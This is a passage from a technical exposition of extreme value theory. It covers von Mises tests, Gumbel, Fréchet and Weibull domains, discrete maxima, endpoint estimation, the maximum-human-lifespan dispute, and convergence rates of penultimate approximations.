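A distribution with density proportional to (1 + sin x)/x² for x above 1 fails the test but still has a limit. The oscillations average out in the integral, so S(x) is close to a constant divided by x, and the distribution is in the Fréchet domain with α = 1. But x·f(x)/S(x) keeps swinging between about 0 and 2, and r′ has no limit. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) reproduces a result of Sidney Resnick that x·f(x)/S(x) must approach α for every distribution in the Fréchet domain whose density never increases. Bingham and Ostaszewski add that every distribution in a domain of attraction has nearly the same tail as one that satisfies a von Mises condition. So a distribution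 fails the test either because its density is rough or because its tail has no limit at all.

### Four distributions step by step

By the quotient rule, and because the derivative of S is −f,

r′(x) = −1 − r(x)·f′(x)/f(x).

For the **normal distribution**, f′/f = −x, so r′(x) = x·r(x) − 1. Feidt proves that S(x) lies between f(x)/x − f(x)/x³ and f(x)/x for every positive x. Dividing by f and multiplying by x shows that x·r(x) lies between 1 − 1/x² and 1. Hence r′(x) lies between −1/x² and 0, so it tends to 0 as x grows, and ξ = 0.

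**The lognormal distribution.** A lognormal variable is Y = e^Z, where Z is standard normal. For the exponential of any variable Z, r for Y is y·r(ln y), with the r of Z on the right, and differentiating gives

r(ln y) + r′(ln y).

For normal Z, both terms approach zero, so ξ = 0 again. The first term, about 1/ln y, shrinks so slowly that lognormal samples of ordinary size look as if ξ were positive.

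If X is exponential with mean σ, then r is always σ, so by the same rule the Pareto variable e^X has ξ = σ.

The lognormal has ξ = 0 even though its moments grow extremely fast. The average of Y^k is e^(k²/2), which is 1.6 for k = 1, 90 for k = 3 and about 5 × 10²¹ for k = 10. For an exponential variable with mean 1, the tenth moment is only 3.6 million. But every lognormal moment is finite, whereas a distribution with positive ξ has infinite moments from some order on. The lognormal is still heavy-tailed under a common definition, used in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026), by which X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every positive λ. A heavy-tailed distribution therefore need not have a positive ξ.

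**Student's t with ν degrees of freedom.** The density is proportional to (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), which gives f′/f = −(ν + 1)x/(ν + x²). For large x the density is close to a constant times x^(−ν−1). Integrating it from x upwards gives the same constant times x^(−ν)/ν, so r(x) is close to x/ν. Therefore

r′(x) → −1 + (ν + 1)/ν = 1/ν.

The Cauchy distribution is the Student t distribution with ν = 1, and it has ξ = 1. With 20 degrees of freedom, as in Davison's comparison with the normal distribution, ξ is only 0.05.

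**The Beta distribution.** A Beta(a, b) variable lies between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to x^(a−1)·(1 − x)^(b−1). Here f′/f = (a − 1)/x − (b − 1)/(1 − x). Near 1 the density is close to a constant times (1 − x)^(b−1), so S is close to the same constant times (1 − x)^b/b, and r(x) is close to (1 − x)/b. Hence

r′(x) → −1 + (b − 1)/b = −1/b.

The parameter a does not affect ξ, because it governs the density near 0. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, with ξ = −1. Bücher and Zhou list ξ = −2 for Beta(1/2, 1/2), the arcsine distribution, whose density rises to infinity at 1.

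The table lists these results, with normalizing constants aₙ and bₙ that make (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ converge. In the rows with nonzero ξ, the limits are the one-parameter Fréchet and Weibull forms. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers.

| Distribution | ξ | bₙ | aₙ | Finite moments of order k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0 | ln n | 1 | all |
| Gamma, shape c, scale 1 | 0 | ln n + (c − 1)·ln ln n − ln Γ(c) | 1 | all |
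| Standard normal | 0 | √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)) | 1/√(2 ln n) | all |
| Lognormal | 0 | e^B, where B is the normal bₙ | e^B/√(2 ln n) | all |
| Pareto, index α | 1/α | 0 | n^(1/α) | k < α |
| Student's t, ν degrees of freedom | 1/ν | 0 | Q(n) | k < ν |
| Beta(a, b) | −1/b | 1 | 1 − Q(n) | all |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/n | all |

For the Cauchy distribution, Feidt uses aₙ = n/π. For the Beta distribution, *On tail behaviour of k-th upper order statistics* gives the scale [n·Γ(a + b)/(Γ(a)Γ(b + 1))]^(−1/b). It prints the index of the limit as a, but its constants imply b.

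When aₙ and bₙ have no simple formula, they can be defined from the tail quantile Q without using a density. *Multivariate Regular Variation on Cones* (2007) sets bₙ = Q(n) and aₙ = Q(en) − Q(n), where e ≈ 2.718, so the scale aₙ is the amount by which the tail quantile rises when the sample becomes e times larger.

### Why the Gumbel domain is so varied

The Gumbel domain contains distributions with very different tails, because ξ = 0 requires only that r′ approach zero. The local scale r(x) may shrink, stay constant or grow without bound, as long as it changes by only a small fraction over a distance r(x). The next table gives r at two tail quantiles, with the Pareto and uniform distributions for comparison.

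| Distribution | ξ | r at Q(1,000) | r at Q(1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Exponential | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lognormal | 0 | 6.5 | 65 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

The lognormal scale grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, but it still grows tenfold as the sample grows a millionfold, which is a large change for a forecast.

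*On convergence of entropy of distribution functions* (2014) describes the limits on this scale. In the Gumbel domain, the auxiliary function becomes negligible compared with the level t if the endpoint x* is infinite, and compared with the remaining distance x* − t if the endpoint is finite. In the Fréchet domain, the scale of the excesses stays at about ξ times the level, and in the Weibull domain it stays at a fixed share of the remaining distance. Each nonzero ξ corresponds to one share, while ξ = 0 covers all the regular ways in which the share can shrink to zero, quickly or very slowly.

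The engineers' Weibull distribution, with S(x) = exp(−x^τ) for positive x, shows much of this range. Its r(x) is x^(1−τ)/τ, which shrinks for τ = 2, equals 1 for τ = 1 and grows as 2√x for τ = 1/2. In each case r′(x) = x^(−τ)·(1 − τ)/τ approaches zero, so the maxima have a Gumbel limit, not a Weibull one. *Characterization of valid auxiliary functions for representations of extreme value distributions* (2023) puts this distribution in the Gumbel domain alongside the normal, lognormal, exponential and gamma.

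A distribution in the Gumbel domain can even have a finite endpoint. Gnedenko gave the example

S(x) = exp(−x/(1 − x)) for x between 0 and 1.

Gnedenko's example is the distribution of E/(1 + E), where E is exponential with mean 1. Its r(x) is (1 − x)², and the derivative −2(1 − x) approaches 0 at the endpoint 1. *Information-theoretic convergence of extreme values to the Gumbel distribution* (2020) gives the centring constant ln n/(1 + ln n), which is 0.874 for n = 1,000 and 0.954 for a billion. For the uniform distribution, Q(n) is 0.999 at n = 1,000. Gnedenko's example has so little probability near 1 that the maximum of even a very large sample is typically some way below it.

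Fraga Alves and Neves (2013) study a family of distributions with a finite right endpoint x* in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*. Their "Negative Fréchet" model has tail quantile Q(n) = x* − (ln n)^(−1/β), with β > 0. A distribution with ξ = 0 may therefore have a finite or an infinite endpoint. The von Mises test works in both cases, and *An extension of the class of regularly varying functions* (2014) states its condition, r′ → 0, for each.

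### Distributions with jumps

Many of the distributions without a limit for their maxima are discrete, like the geometric distribution. P(Mₙ ≤ u) is close to exp(−n·S(u)), so a limit requires levels uₙ for which n·S(uₙ) approaches a given positive number τ. If S falls in large steps, it may skip the value τ/n.

Feidt cites a theorem from the book by Leadbetter and colleagues that makes this exact. Let S(x−) be the probability that X is at least x, whereas S(x) is the probability that X is greater than x. Suitable levels exist if and only if

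S(x)/S(x−) → 1 as x approaches the upper endpoint.

In other words, the probability of hitting x exactly must become negligible compared with the probability of reaching x at all.

For the number of tosses of a fair coin up to the first head, S(k) = 2^(−k), and the ratio is 1/2 at every whole number. If 1,024 people each toss a coin until a head comes up, the chance that nobody needs more than 10 tosses is 0.37. With 1,536 people it is 0.22. With 2,048 people, the chance that nobody needs more than 11 tosses is 0.37 again. Each doubling of the sample shifts the distribution of the maximum by one toss and leaves its shape almost unchanged, but the shape is different at sample sizes in between, so it does not converge.

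For the Poisson distribution the ratio approaches 0, which is even further from 1. Feidt's calculation shows that, for large k, a Poisson variable that is at least k almost certainly equals k. Among a billion Poisson values with mean 1, the largest is either 11 or 12 with probability 0.94. Because the maximum is nearly always one of two neighbouring numbers, rescaling cannot give it a smooth limiting distribution.

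A distribution with positive probability at a finite upper endpoint, like the binomial distribution in Feidt's examples, has no extreme value limit either. If human graders rated each query's danger from 1 to 5 and gave 1% of queries a 5, the worst of 1,000 ratings would almost certainly be 5, and there would be no tail above 5 to extrapolate.

A discrete distribution can still have an extreme value limit. When Pareto values are rounded up to whole numbers, the relative size of the jumps in S shrinks as the values grow. With α = 1, the ratio S(x)/S(x−) is 0.9 at x = 10 and 0.99 at x = 100. The rounded variable has no density, so the von Mises test does not apply, but Feidt shows that the variable keeps the Fréchet limit of the original.

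A continuous distribution may also have no limit. For positive x, S(x) = exp(−x − sin x) is a continuous survival function. But the probability that a value exceeds t + y, given that it exceeds t, is exp(−y − sin(t + y) + sin t), which keeps varying with where t falls in the sine cycle, however large t is.

When the jumps are small compared with the spread of the maximum, the Gumbel formula is still a good approximation. Feidt bounds the error for geometric data, where q is the probability of failure on each trial. A Gumbel distribution restricted to a grid of points is within (ln n)/(qn) + 1/n of the true distribution of the maximum. For q = 1/2 and n = 1,000, this bound is 0.015. Using the continuous Gumbel formula instead adds up to ln(1/q)/e to the bound, which is 0.25 for q = 1/2 but only 0.0004 for q = 0.999. Poisson data behave similarly. Feidt reports a 1997 theorem of Anderson and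 colleagues that the Poisson maximum has a Gumbel limit if the mean grows with n faster than (ln n)³.

### Tails heavier than any power

The Fréchet domain requires S to fall roughly like x^(−α) for some positive α. Some distributions have tails that fall more slowly than every such power. Consider S(x) = 1/ln x for x above e. Multiplying the level by a fixed number hardly affects the chance of exceeding it, since

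S(tx)/S(t) = ln t/(ln t + ln x) → 1.

For this distribution, squaring a level halves the chance of exceeding it. The chance of exceeding a million is 7.2%, and the chance of exceeding a million million is 3.6%. Here r(x) = x·ln x, so r′(x) = 1 + ln x grows without bound, as if ξ were infinite. No moment of positive order is finite.

The logarithm of such a variable has a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The logarithm of the largest of 1,000 values therefore lies between 334 and 19,500 with probability 90% (see the earlier table of maxima), so the maximum lies between about 10¹⁴⁵ and 10⁸⁴⁷⁰. The maxima vary too widely for any shift and stretch to bring them to a fixed non-degenerate distribution.

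*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* describes a related effect for the log-Cauchy distribution, the exponential of a Cauchy variable. If two independent values both exceed a very high level, one will typically be much larger than the other. For Pareto data, the ratio of the larger value to the smaller still varies, but it does not tend to grow as the level rises. For data from the engineers' Weibull distribution, the ratio approaches 1.

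A different kind of rescaling can recover a limit. In the example, the logarithm of the maximum divided by n approaches a Fréchet distribution, so the n-th root of the maximum converges. *Distance between exact and approximate distributions of partial maxima under power normalization* (2016) covers the general method, which rescales the maximum and then raises it to a power. The possible limits then form six families instead of three.

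Power normalization covers a wider class of distributions, but the form of the limit no longer distinguishes a tail with infinite variance from a normal one. In the table of constants in *Extreme Limit Theory of Competing Risks under Power Normalization* (2023), the normal distribution and the Pareto distributions of every index α have the same limit, and α appears only in the constants.

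## When does a score have a largest possible value?

Every distribution in the Weibull domain has a largest possible value, and no distribution in the Fréchet domain does. An analyst whose GPD fit gives a negative ξ can calculate this value from the fit, but the estimate is much less certain than a forecast of the largest score in a sample.

### The endpoint formula

With a negative ξ, the bracket in the GPD formula reaches zero at an excess of −σ/ξ, so the fitted tail above a threshold u ends at

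x* = u − σ/ξ.

With u = 4, σ = 0.8 and ξ = −0.1, the endpoint is 12. If the GPD holds exactly, any higher threshold gives the same endpoint, by threshold stability.

Subtracting the formula for the tail quantile Q(n) from x* leaves

x* − Q(n) = (x* − u)·(nζ)^ξ.

The gap between the tail quantile and the endpoint therefore shrinks in proportion to n^ξ. Halving the gap requires a sample 2^(−1/ξ) times as large, which is 2 times for ξ = −1, 4 times for ξ = −1/2 and 1,024 times for ξ = −0.1.

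The Beta(2, 2) distribution has the density 6x(1 − x) between 0 and 1 and the survival function

S(x) = (1 − x)²·(1 + 2x).

When x is near 1, the last factor is almost 3, so S(x) ≈ 3(1 − x)² and Q(n) ≈ 1 − 1/√(3n). The gap between Q(n) and 1 shrinks like n^(−1/2), which matches the rule that a Beta(a, b) distribution has ξ = −1/b.

| n | Q(n) | Gap to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.804 | 0.196 |
| 1,000 | 0.9816 | 0.0184 |
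| 1 million | 0.99942 | 0.00058 |
| 1 billion | 0.999982 | 0.000018 |

In *Is there a cap on longevity?*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) estimated σ = 1.546 years and ξ = −0.108 for Japanese people who lived past 110. The implied maximum age is 110 + 1.546/0.108 = 124.3 years. Because ξ is so close to zero, ages approach this limit very slowly. Under this fit, one in 1,000 people who reach 110 would live past 117.5, one in a million past 121.1 and one in a billion past 122.8, which is still 1.5 years below the limit.

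### How sensitive the endpoint is

The next table uses the earlier invented fit, with u = 4, σ = 0.8 and 5% of scores above the threshold, and varies only ξ.

| Shape ξ | Endpoint | Q(10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8 | 6.8 |
| −0.1 | 12 | 7.7 |
| −0.05 | 20 | 8.3 |
| −0.01 | 84 | 8.8 |
| 0 | none | 9.0 |

Changing ξ from −0.2 to −0.1 moves the endpoint from 4 to 8 above the threshold, but raises the forecast for 10,000 scores by less than one. The distance from the threshold to the endpoint is σ/|ξ|, which grows without limit as ξ approaches zero. When ξ is near zero, a tiny error in it can therefore move the endpoint far while hardly affecting Q(n).

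When the true value of ξ is −0.1, an estimate from 50 excesses has a standard error of about 0.13. A 95% confidence interval around an estimate of −0.1 then runs from roughly −0.35 to 0.15, which includes values of ξ for which the distribution has no upper endpoint. It would take about 320 excesses for an estimate of −0.1 to be two standard errors below zero.

The errors in the estimated endpoint are also lopsided. Belzile and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets of 513 lifetimes from the Japanese fit, whose true endpoint is 124.3. The estimated endpoints tended to be too low, but a few were above 150, and in about 0.3% of the data sets the estimate of ξ was positive. A symmetric interval around the estimate would therefore be very misleading. The researchers instead used a profile likelihood, which finds the best fit for each candidate endpoint, and kept the candidates that fit the data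 almost as well as the best one. The resulting interval can extend much further above the estimate than below it, or have no upper end.

### Bounded scores and negative shapes

By definition, an elicitation probability p cannot exceed 1, but this does not imply that its distribution has a negative ξ or extends all the way to 1. If 60% were the highest rate at which any query produced the target behaviour, the endpoint would be 0.6.

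If a score is bounded above, its limiting ξ cannot be positive, because every distribution in the Fréchet domain has an infinite endpoint. But ξ can be zero, as in Gnedenko's example S(x) = exp(−x/(1 − x)), which has its endpoint at 1 and belongs to the Gumbel domain. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) therefore treats finite endpoints with ξ = 0 and ξ < 0 together.

The estimated ξ of a bounded score can be positive. Suppose that 5% of elicitation probabilities exceed 0.001 and that the fit gives σ = 0.001 and ξ = 1. Then Q(n) ≈ 0.00005n, so the forecast probability exceeds 1 when n is above 20,000. Such a fit may still describe the sample well if all the scores in it are far below the bound. Transforming the probability p to a scale with no upper bound avoids impossible forecasts but also changes ξ.

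A fitted endpoint below the definitional bound is a claim about the distribution, and it may be false. In Gnedenko's example, the GPD closest to the tail just above a level t has scale r(t) = (1 − t)² and shape r′(t) = −2(1 − t), so it ends at

t + (1 − t)²/(2(1 − t)) = (1 + t)/2,

always halfway between the threshold and the true endpoint. At t = 0.75, which 5% of scores exceed, the GPD has ξ = −0.5 and ends at 0.875. The true probability of exceeding 0.875 is e^(−7), or about one in 1,100. A sample of 1,000 scores could easily contain none, but a billion queries would include about 900,000 scores above the supposed maximum.

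### Why maximum likelihood has trouble with endpoints

A GPD with negative ξ has a finite upper endpoint that depends on its parameters. The likelihood is zero if this endpoint is below the largest observation, so a maximum-likelihood fit always places it at or above that observation. Future observations may still exceed the fitted endpoint.

The difficulty depends on how the density behaves near the endpoint, where it is proportional to (x* − x)^(b−1) with b = −1/ξ. If ξ is below −1, then b is less than 1 and the density grows to infinity at x*. Placing the endpoint just above the largest observation can then make the likelihood as large as desired, whatever the other data are. Software has to exclude such solutions, and even then maximum likelihood estimates are not guaranteed to approach the true parameters as the sample grows when ξ is below −1.

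If ξ is between −1 and −1/2, the estimates do approach the true values as the number of extremes grows, which statisticians call consistency. But the usual standard errors fail, as Richard Smith showed in 1985. They depend on the average of the squared derivative of the log density with respect to the parameters, known as the Fisher information. For the endpoint this derivative is (b − 1)/(x* − x), so the average contains the integral of

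(x* − x)^(b−3),

which is finite only if b is greater than 2, that is, if ξ is above −1/2. When the integral is infinite, the standard formula gives an error of zero, which cannot be right for any finite sample.

The sample maximum also helps explain the limit at −1/2. The largest of k excesses lies within a distance of order k^ξ of the endpoint. For ξ below −1/2, this distance shrinks faster than 1/√k, the usual rate for an average. The few largest observations then determine the endpoint more precisely than the bulk of the excesses, so the errors do not average out into a normal distribution. Beta(2, 2) has ξ = −1/2, exactly on the boundary.

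Bücher and Zhou state that, for both block maxima and threshold excesses, maximum likelihood is consistent for ξ above −1 and asymptotically normal for ξ above −1/2. The classical results assumed that block maxima follow the GEV distribution exactly. Dombry and Ferreira (2017), in *Maximum likelihood estimators based on the block maxima method*, proved asymptotic normality when the maxima follow it only approximately, and noted that the changing range of possible values made the proof "quite technical". They also showed that, in large samples, a standard search algorithm that starts close enough to the estimate will very probably find it.

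The method of probability-weighted moments instead matches weighted averages of the data to those of the model. It is consistent for every ξ below 1, including values below −1, but its estimated endpoint can fall below the largest observation. For five excesses of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.9, it gives ξ = −2.75 and a maximum excess of 1.55, below the observed 1.9.

### Knowing the endpoint in advance

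If the analyst knows x*, the scale must be σ = −ξ(x* − u), and ξ is the only parameter left to estimate. The excess model simplifies to

S(x) ≈ ζ·[(x* − x)/(x* − u)]^(−1/ξ).

For scores above u, ln[(x* − u)/(x* − X)] then has an exponential distribution with mean −ξ. The average of this logarithm over the k excesses estimates −ξ and is Hill's estimator applied to 1/(x* − X). The range of possible values no longer depends on an unknown parameter, so the restrictions at ξ = −1 and ξ = −1/2 no longer apply. The standard error falls to |ξ|/√k, which for ξ = −0.1 and 50 excesses is 0.014, a ninth of the error with an unknown endpoint.

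This gain requires the true endpoint of the distribution, which may differ from the bound in the definition. If the scores stop at 0.6 and the analyst uses x* = 1, the transformed score 1/(1 − X) never exceeds 2.5, so it has no power-law tail for Hill's estimator to measure. Even when the endpoint is correct, ξ need not be negative. In Gnedenko's example, 1/(1 − X) is 1 plus an exponential variable, and the estimate of ξ would move towards zero as the threshold rose.

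### The dispute over a maximum human lifespan

Researchers have fitted the GPD to the years people live beyond a high age to study whether human life has an upper limit. The hazard rate, which demographers call the force of mortality, is 1/(σ + ξy) at y years above the threshold. If ξ is negative, the hazard rate rises to infinity at a finite age, which is the upper limit. If ξ is zero, the rate is constant and there is no limit.

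*Limits to human life span through extreme value theory* (Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan, 2019) analysed the ages at death of about 285,000 Dutch residents who died between 1986 and 2015 aged 92 or older. It reported "compelling statistical evidence" for an upper limit in both sexes and found no trend in that limit, although the number of people reaching 95 almost tripled. Tilburg University's *The oldest human does not get any older* (2017) gave estimated limits of 115.7 years for women and 114.1 for men.

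Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, reached the opposite conclusion, that there is no finite limit, using data on far fewer but much older people. They used 566 lifetimes above 110 from the International Database on Longevity, where each age at death has been individually checked. They could not reject ξ = 0, and the best-fitting exponential distribution had a mean of 1.34 years. At any age above 110, a person would therefore have about a 47% chance of living another year.

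Part of the disagreement concerns how the data were collected. A database of deaths up to a given date leaves out people who were still alive then, so recent generations appear to die younger than they really do. In Belzile and colleagues' example, nobody born in France in 1910 could appear in data ending in 2017 with an age at death of 108 or more. Correcting for this effect, known as truncation, can change the sign of ξ. Rootzén and Zholud's Japanese data gave a limit of 116.0 years when they ignored truncation and no limit when they corrected for it. Einmahl and colleagues grouped deaths by calendar year without such a correction. As more people reached their nineties, each year's deaths included a larger share at relatively young ages, which lowers the estimated limit.

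The choice of threshold also matters. In *Human mortality at extreme age*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) fitted the GPD to French deaths above each of seven thresholds, allowing for truncation. The last column below shows the result of applying the endpoint formula to their rounded estimates.

| Threshold age | People above it | ξ (standard error) | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 9,808 | −0.06 (0.01) | about 133 |
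| 106 | 5,026 | −0.04 (0.01) | about 146 |
| 107 | 2,471 | −0.04 (0.02) | about 145 |
| 108 | 1,208 | −0.02 (0.03) | about 180 |
| 109 | 548 | 0.01 (0.05) | none |
| 110 | 241 | 0.05 (0.08) | none |

The data include Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days, the longest lifetime reliably recorded. Her influence on the estimate of ξ grows as the threshold rises and fewer people remain above it. In Italian data, which do not include her, the estimate also rose, from −0.05 at a threshold of 105 years to 0.03 at 109.

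A distribution with no upper limit can produce this pattern. In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz proposed that the force of mortality grows by a constant percentage each year. If the rate of growth is g, the GPD closest to the distribution just above age u has a negative ξ and ends at u + 1/g. With 10% growth a year, this false limit is about ten and a half years above the threshold. As the threshold rises, the false limit rises by the same amount and ξ approaches zero. When the GPD at the threshold has ξ = −0.2, about one person in 5,400 who reaches the threshold will live past the false limit.

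Belzile and colleagues looked for this effect in the Dutch data that Einmahl and colleagues used. After they allowed for truncation, the estimated ξ rose steadily with the threshold, and tests rejected a single GPD above ages 98 and 101. The negative ξ near age 100 seems real, but extrapolating it to ages 115 or 120 assumes that mortality keeps rising in the same way, and data on the oldest people on record do not support that.

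Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, replied that failing to reject ξ = 0 does not prove that ξ is zero. They considered a rising force of mortality the more natural starting assumption, since mortality rises throughout adult life. The criticism is fair, and Belzile and colleagues partly answered it by calculating how likely their tests were to detect a limit if one existed. With the French, Italian and international data combined, the probability of detection was 99% for a limit of 125 years, 88% for 130 years and 72% for 135 years. Belzile and colleagues concluded that a limit below about 130 is implausible, though higher limits remain possible. Their analysis is not neutral, since Rootzén and Zholud are among its co-authors.

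In the newest large study, *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, Robben and Kleinow (2026) again found a limit. They used data on about 22,000 people above 100 in Belgium and about 27,000 in the Netherlands, allowed for truncation, and estimated ξ as −0.135 and −0.114 respectively. With one ξ per country and a scale that varied with sex, household and other characteristics, the median limits were 117.6 and 117.7 years.

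For native Belgian widows living in institutions, σ was e^0.750, or 2.12 years, and the limit was 100 + 2.12/0.135, or about 115.6. For those living alone at 100, the limit was 120.7. Robben and Kleinow point out that household type partly reflects health, so these limits are hard to interpret as biological ceilings. Their threshold of 100 is also below the ages at which Belzile and colleagues found stable estimates of ξ.

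Milholland and colleagues proposed calling the age at which survival has zero probability the "limit", and the age at which it falls below a chosen small probability the "effective limit". Even with a 50% chance of surviving each year, a person aged 110 has less than one chance in a trillion of reaching 150. The effective limit depends much less on the sign of ξ than the limit does. Rootzén and Zholud expected about 3,000 people to die above the age of 110 in western Europe, North America and Japan between 2018 and 2042, if numbers grew linearly. The age that one in 3,000 of them would exceed is 120.7 under their exponential model, which has no limit, and 118.3 under the Japanese fit, which has a limit of 124.3.

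## How large must a sample be before the limit is a good approximation?

The false limits on human lifespan arose because the shape of the best-fitting GPD changes with the threshold. How much this matters depends on how fast a distribution approaches its limit, which varies widely. The limit is a good approximation for a sample of ten from an exponential distribution, but a sample of a billion from a normal distribution still gives a visibly wrong shape.

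For averages, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation by a constant divided by √n whenever the distribution has a finite third moment. Gomes points out that no such theorem exists for maxima, because the rate of convergence depends strongly on the tail of F and on the normalizing constants.

### Three rates

For the maximum of n exponential values, the distribution function F(x + ln n)ⁿ equals (1 − τ/n)ⁿ with τ = e^(−x), and its limit is e^(−τ). The two differ by about τ²e^(−τ)/(2n). This difference is largest at τ = 2, where it is about 0.27/n, or 0.03 for n = 10 and 0.0003 for n = 1,000. The Pareto and uniform distributions have the same error, because in all three cases n·S(aₙx + bₙ), where S = 1 − F, equals its limit exactly, and the only approximation is replacing (1 − τ/n)ⁿ with e^(−τ).

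For the normal distribution, n·S(aₙx + bₙ) is only close to its limit, because the local scale r = S/f keeps shrinking farther into the tail. Near Q(n), r′ is roughly −1/(2 ln n), and no choice of aₙ and bₙ can remove the effect of this change. The error therefore shrinks only like 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the sample size.

Peter Hall proved this in 1979. He chose bₙ as the solution of 2πb²·exp(b²) = n² and set aₙ = 1/bₙ. The largest gap between the distribution of the normalized maximum and the Gumbel distribution then lies between C₁/ln n and C₂/ln n for two positive constants, with C₂ at most 3 for large n, and no other normalizing constants give a faster rate. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, found the exact leading term, which is about 1.3/(4 ln n), a ninth of Hall's upper bound. For the textbook constants in the earlier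 table, the leading term is

(ln ln n)²/(16e·ln n),

which eventually shrinks more slowly. Liao, Peng and colleagues (2012), in *Rates of convergence of extremes from skew normal samples*, showed that 1/ln n is also the best rate for lopsided versions of the normal distribution.

These formulas are accurate only for very large n. For 1,000 normal values, the actual gap is about 0.05 with either set of constants, but the leading term for the textbook constants is only 0.012. The neglected terms are not yet small because ln ln n grows so slowly. Smith and Weissman's recipe, bₙ = Q(n) and aₙ = r(Q(n)), gives a gap of 0.018 at this sample size. Its gap is a little under a quarter of |r′(Q(n))| whenever r′ is small.

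Convergence is even slower for the lognormal distribution, because its r′ is the sum of the normal r and r′, and the normal r is roughly 1/√(2 ln n) at the tail quantile. The error therefore shrinks like 1/√(ln n), so halving it eventually requires raising the sample size to the fourth power. The next table gives the largest gap between the true distribution of the maximum and the Gumbel distribution, using Smith and Weissman's constants.

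| Sample size n | Exponential | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| 1 million | 0.0000003 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000000003 | 0.006 | 0.031 |

### Matching the shape to the sample size

Fisher and Tippett showed in 1928 that a Weibull-type distribution, with a negative ξ, approximates normal maxima more closely than the limiting distribution does. This was the first penultimate approximation, a GEV distribution or GPD whose shape parameter is chosen for the actual sample size or threshold instead of the limit.

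Richard Smith gave a general recipe in an unpublished paper of 1987. Instead of the limit of r′ in the von Mises test, he used the value of r′ at the level of interest, which is r′(u) for excesses over u and, to a close approximation, r′(Q(n)) for the maximum of n values. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* gives the exact relation behind the recipe:

S(u + r(u)x)/S(u) = [1 + r′(y)x]^(−1/r′(y)) for some y between u and u + r(u)x.

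A GPD with scale r(u) is therefore exact at any one level if its shape is r′(y) for a particular point y between the threshold and that level. Since y depends on the level, in general no single shape is exact at every level.

| n | r′(Q(n)), normal | r′(Q(n)), lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.082 | 0.215 |
| 1 million | −0.039 | 0.163 |
| 1 billion | −0.026 | 0.137 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

For the maximum of 1,000 normal values, changing the shape from 0 to −0.082 reduces the largest gap from 0.018 to about 0.002. For a broad class of distributions, which Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2019) discuss in *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model*, using the matched shape ξₙ instead of the limiting shape ξ reduces the error from the order of ξₙ − ξ to the order of (ξₙ − ξ)². For the normal distribution, the error falls from the order of 1/ln n to the order of 1/(ln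 n)². Gomes and Dinis Pestana observed in 1986 that such improvements also occur outside the Gumbel domain.

Maximum-likelihood estimates from real samples tend to be closer to the matched shape than to the limiting one, so a clearly positive estimate of ξ is not strong evidence of a power-law tail. The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Student's t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom has a limiting ξ of 0.05, but its matched shape r′(Q(1,000)) is −0.014.

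### From a thousand to a billion

Since S(Q(n)) = 1/n and the derivative of ln S is −1/r, the graph of Q(n) against ln n has slope r(Q(n)). Extrapolating a tail therefore means predicting how this slope will change.

Suppose an analyst knows Q(1,000) exactly, along with r and r′ at that point. With no sampling error, any error in a forecast of Q(1 billion) comes from the approximation. For the standard normal distribution, Q(1,000) = 3.0902, r = 0.2970 and r′ = −0.0822. The ratio of the two sample sizes is a million, and its natural logarithm is 13.816.

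1. The straight line keeps the slope constant, as if ξ were 0. It gives 3.0902 + 0.2970 × 13.816 = 7.19.
2. The GPD with the local shape needs 1,000,000^(−0.0822) = 0.321. Then (0.321 − 1)/(−0.0822) = 8.257, and the forecast is 3.0902 + 0.2970 × 8.257 = 5.54.
3. The true value is 6.00.

For the standard lognormal distribution, Q(1,000) = e^3.0902 = 21.98, r = 21.98 × 0.2970 = 6.529 and r′ = 0.2970 − 0.0822 = 0.2148. The straight-line forecast is 21.98 + 6.529 × 13.816 = 112, where 13.816 is ln 1,000,000. The GPD forecast is 21.98 + 6.529 × (1,000,000^0.2148 − 1)/0.2148 = 21.98 + 6.529 × 18.44/0.2148 = 582.

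| Distribution | True Q(1 billion) | Straight line | GPD with local ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.00 | 7.19 | 5.54 |
| Lognormal | 403 | 112 | 582 |

The line is wrong because the slope changes between n = 1,000 and n = 1 billion. For normal data, the slope falls by almost half, so the line ends too high. For lognormal data, the slope rises tenfold, so the line ends far too low.

The GPD includes the change in r but overestimates it, because r changes at a constant rate in x under a GPD, while in both distributions the true rate of change slows as x grows. If r for the normal distribution kept falling by 0.0822 per unit of x, it would be only 0.058 at x = 6.00, about a third of its true value. If r for the lognormal kept rising by 0.2148 per unit, it would reach 88 at x = 403 instead of 65. A constant shape of −0.053 would give the right normal forecast, and 0.175 the right lognormal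 one. Both lie between the local shapes at the two sample sizes, as the exact relation requires.

The errors are larger when we measure them as probabilities. About 15 in a billion normal values exceed 5.54, but only one in three trillion exceeds 7.19. About 1,200 in a billion lognormal values exceed 112, but only one in ten billion exceeds 582.

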